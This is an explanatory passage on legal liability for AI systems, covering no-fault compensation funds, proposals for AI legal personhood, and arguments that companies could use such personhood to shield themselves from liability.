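Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes an alternative for highly automated vehicles, a national fund that would compensate people for bodily injuries without proof of fault. Manufacturers would pay assessments into the fund, and victims would not have to find out which component or company had failed. However, each manufacturer would have less reason to improve safety unless its assessment rose with its own accidents.

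### Personhood as a shield

Making an AI system a legal person would let victims sue it directly. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea that year in *Of, for, and by the people* because they feared that people would use artificial persons to protect themselves from liability for their own conduct.

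One example is the International Tin Council, which governments created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the governments did not owe the council's debts because the council was a separate legal person.

The worked example shows how little it would cost a company to repeat this. Suppose the law made the chemical company's agent a legal person, responsible for its own accidents, and the company gave it $100,000. The company could lose at most $100,000, so its expected losses from going without a supervisor would be $6,000 a year. The claim that the agent is a separate actor, which has persuaded almost no court, would become a complete defense against liability above $100,000.

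Supporters of AI personhood may reply that businesses can already limit their losses by running risky activities through subsidiaries, and that judges occasionally look past a subsidiary when its owner has abused it. But a subsidiary has human directors, and an AI agent may have no equivalent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Gervais and Nay similarly think that attributing an AI system's conduct to people and firms achieves what personhood is supposed to achieve.

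A legislature could require each artificial person to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. Victims would then be as well off as under compulsory insurance, but the company that chose the agent's task would no longer be liable for the harm.
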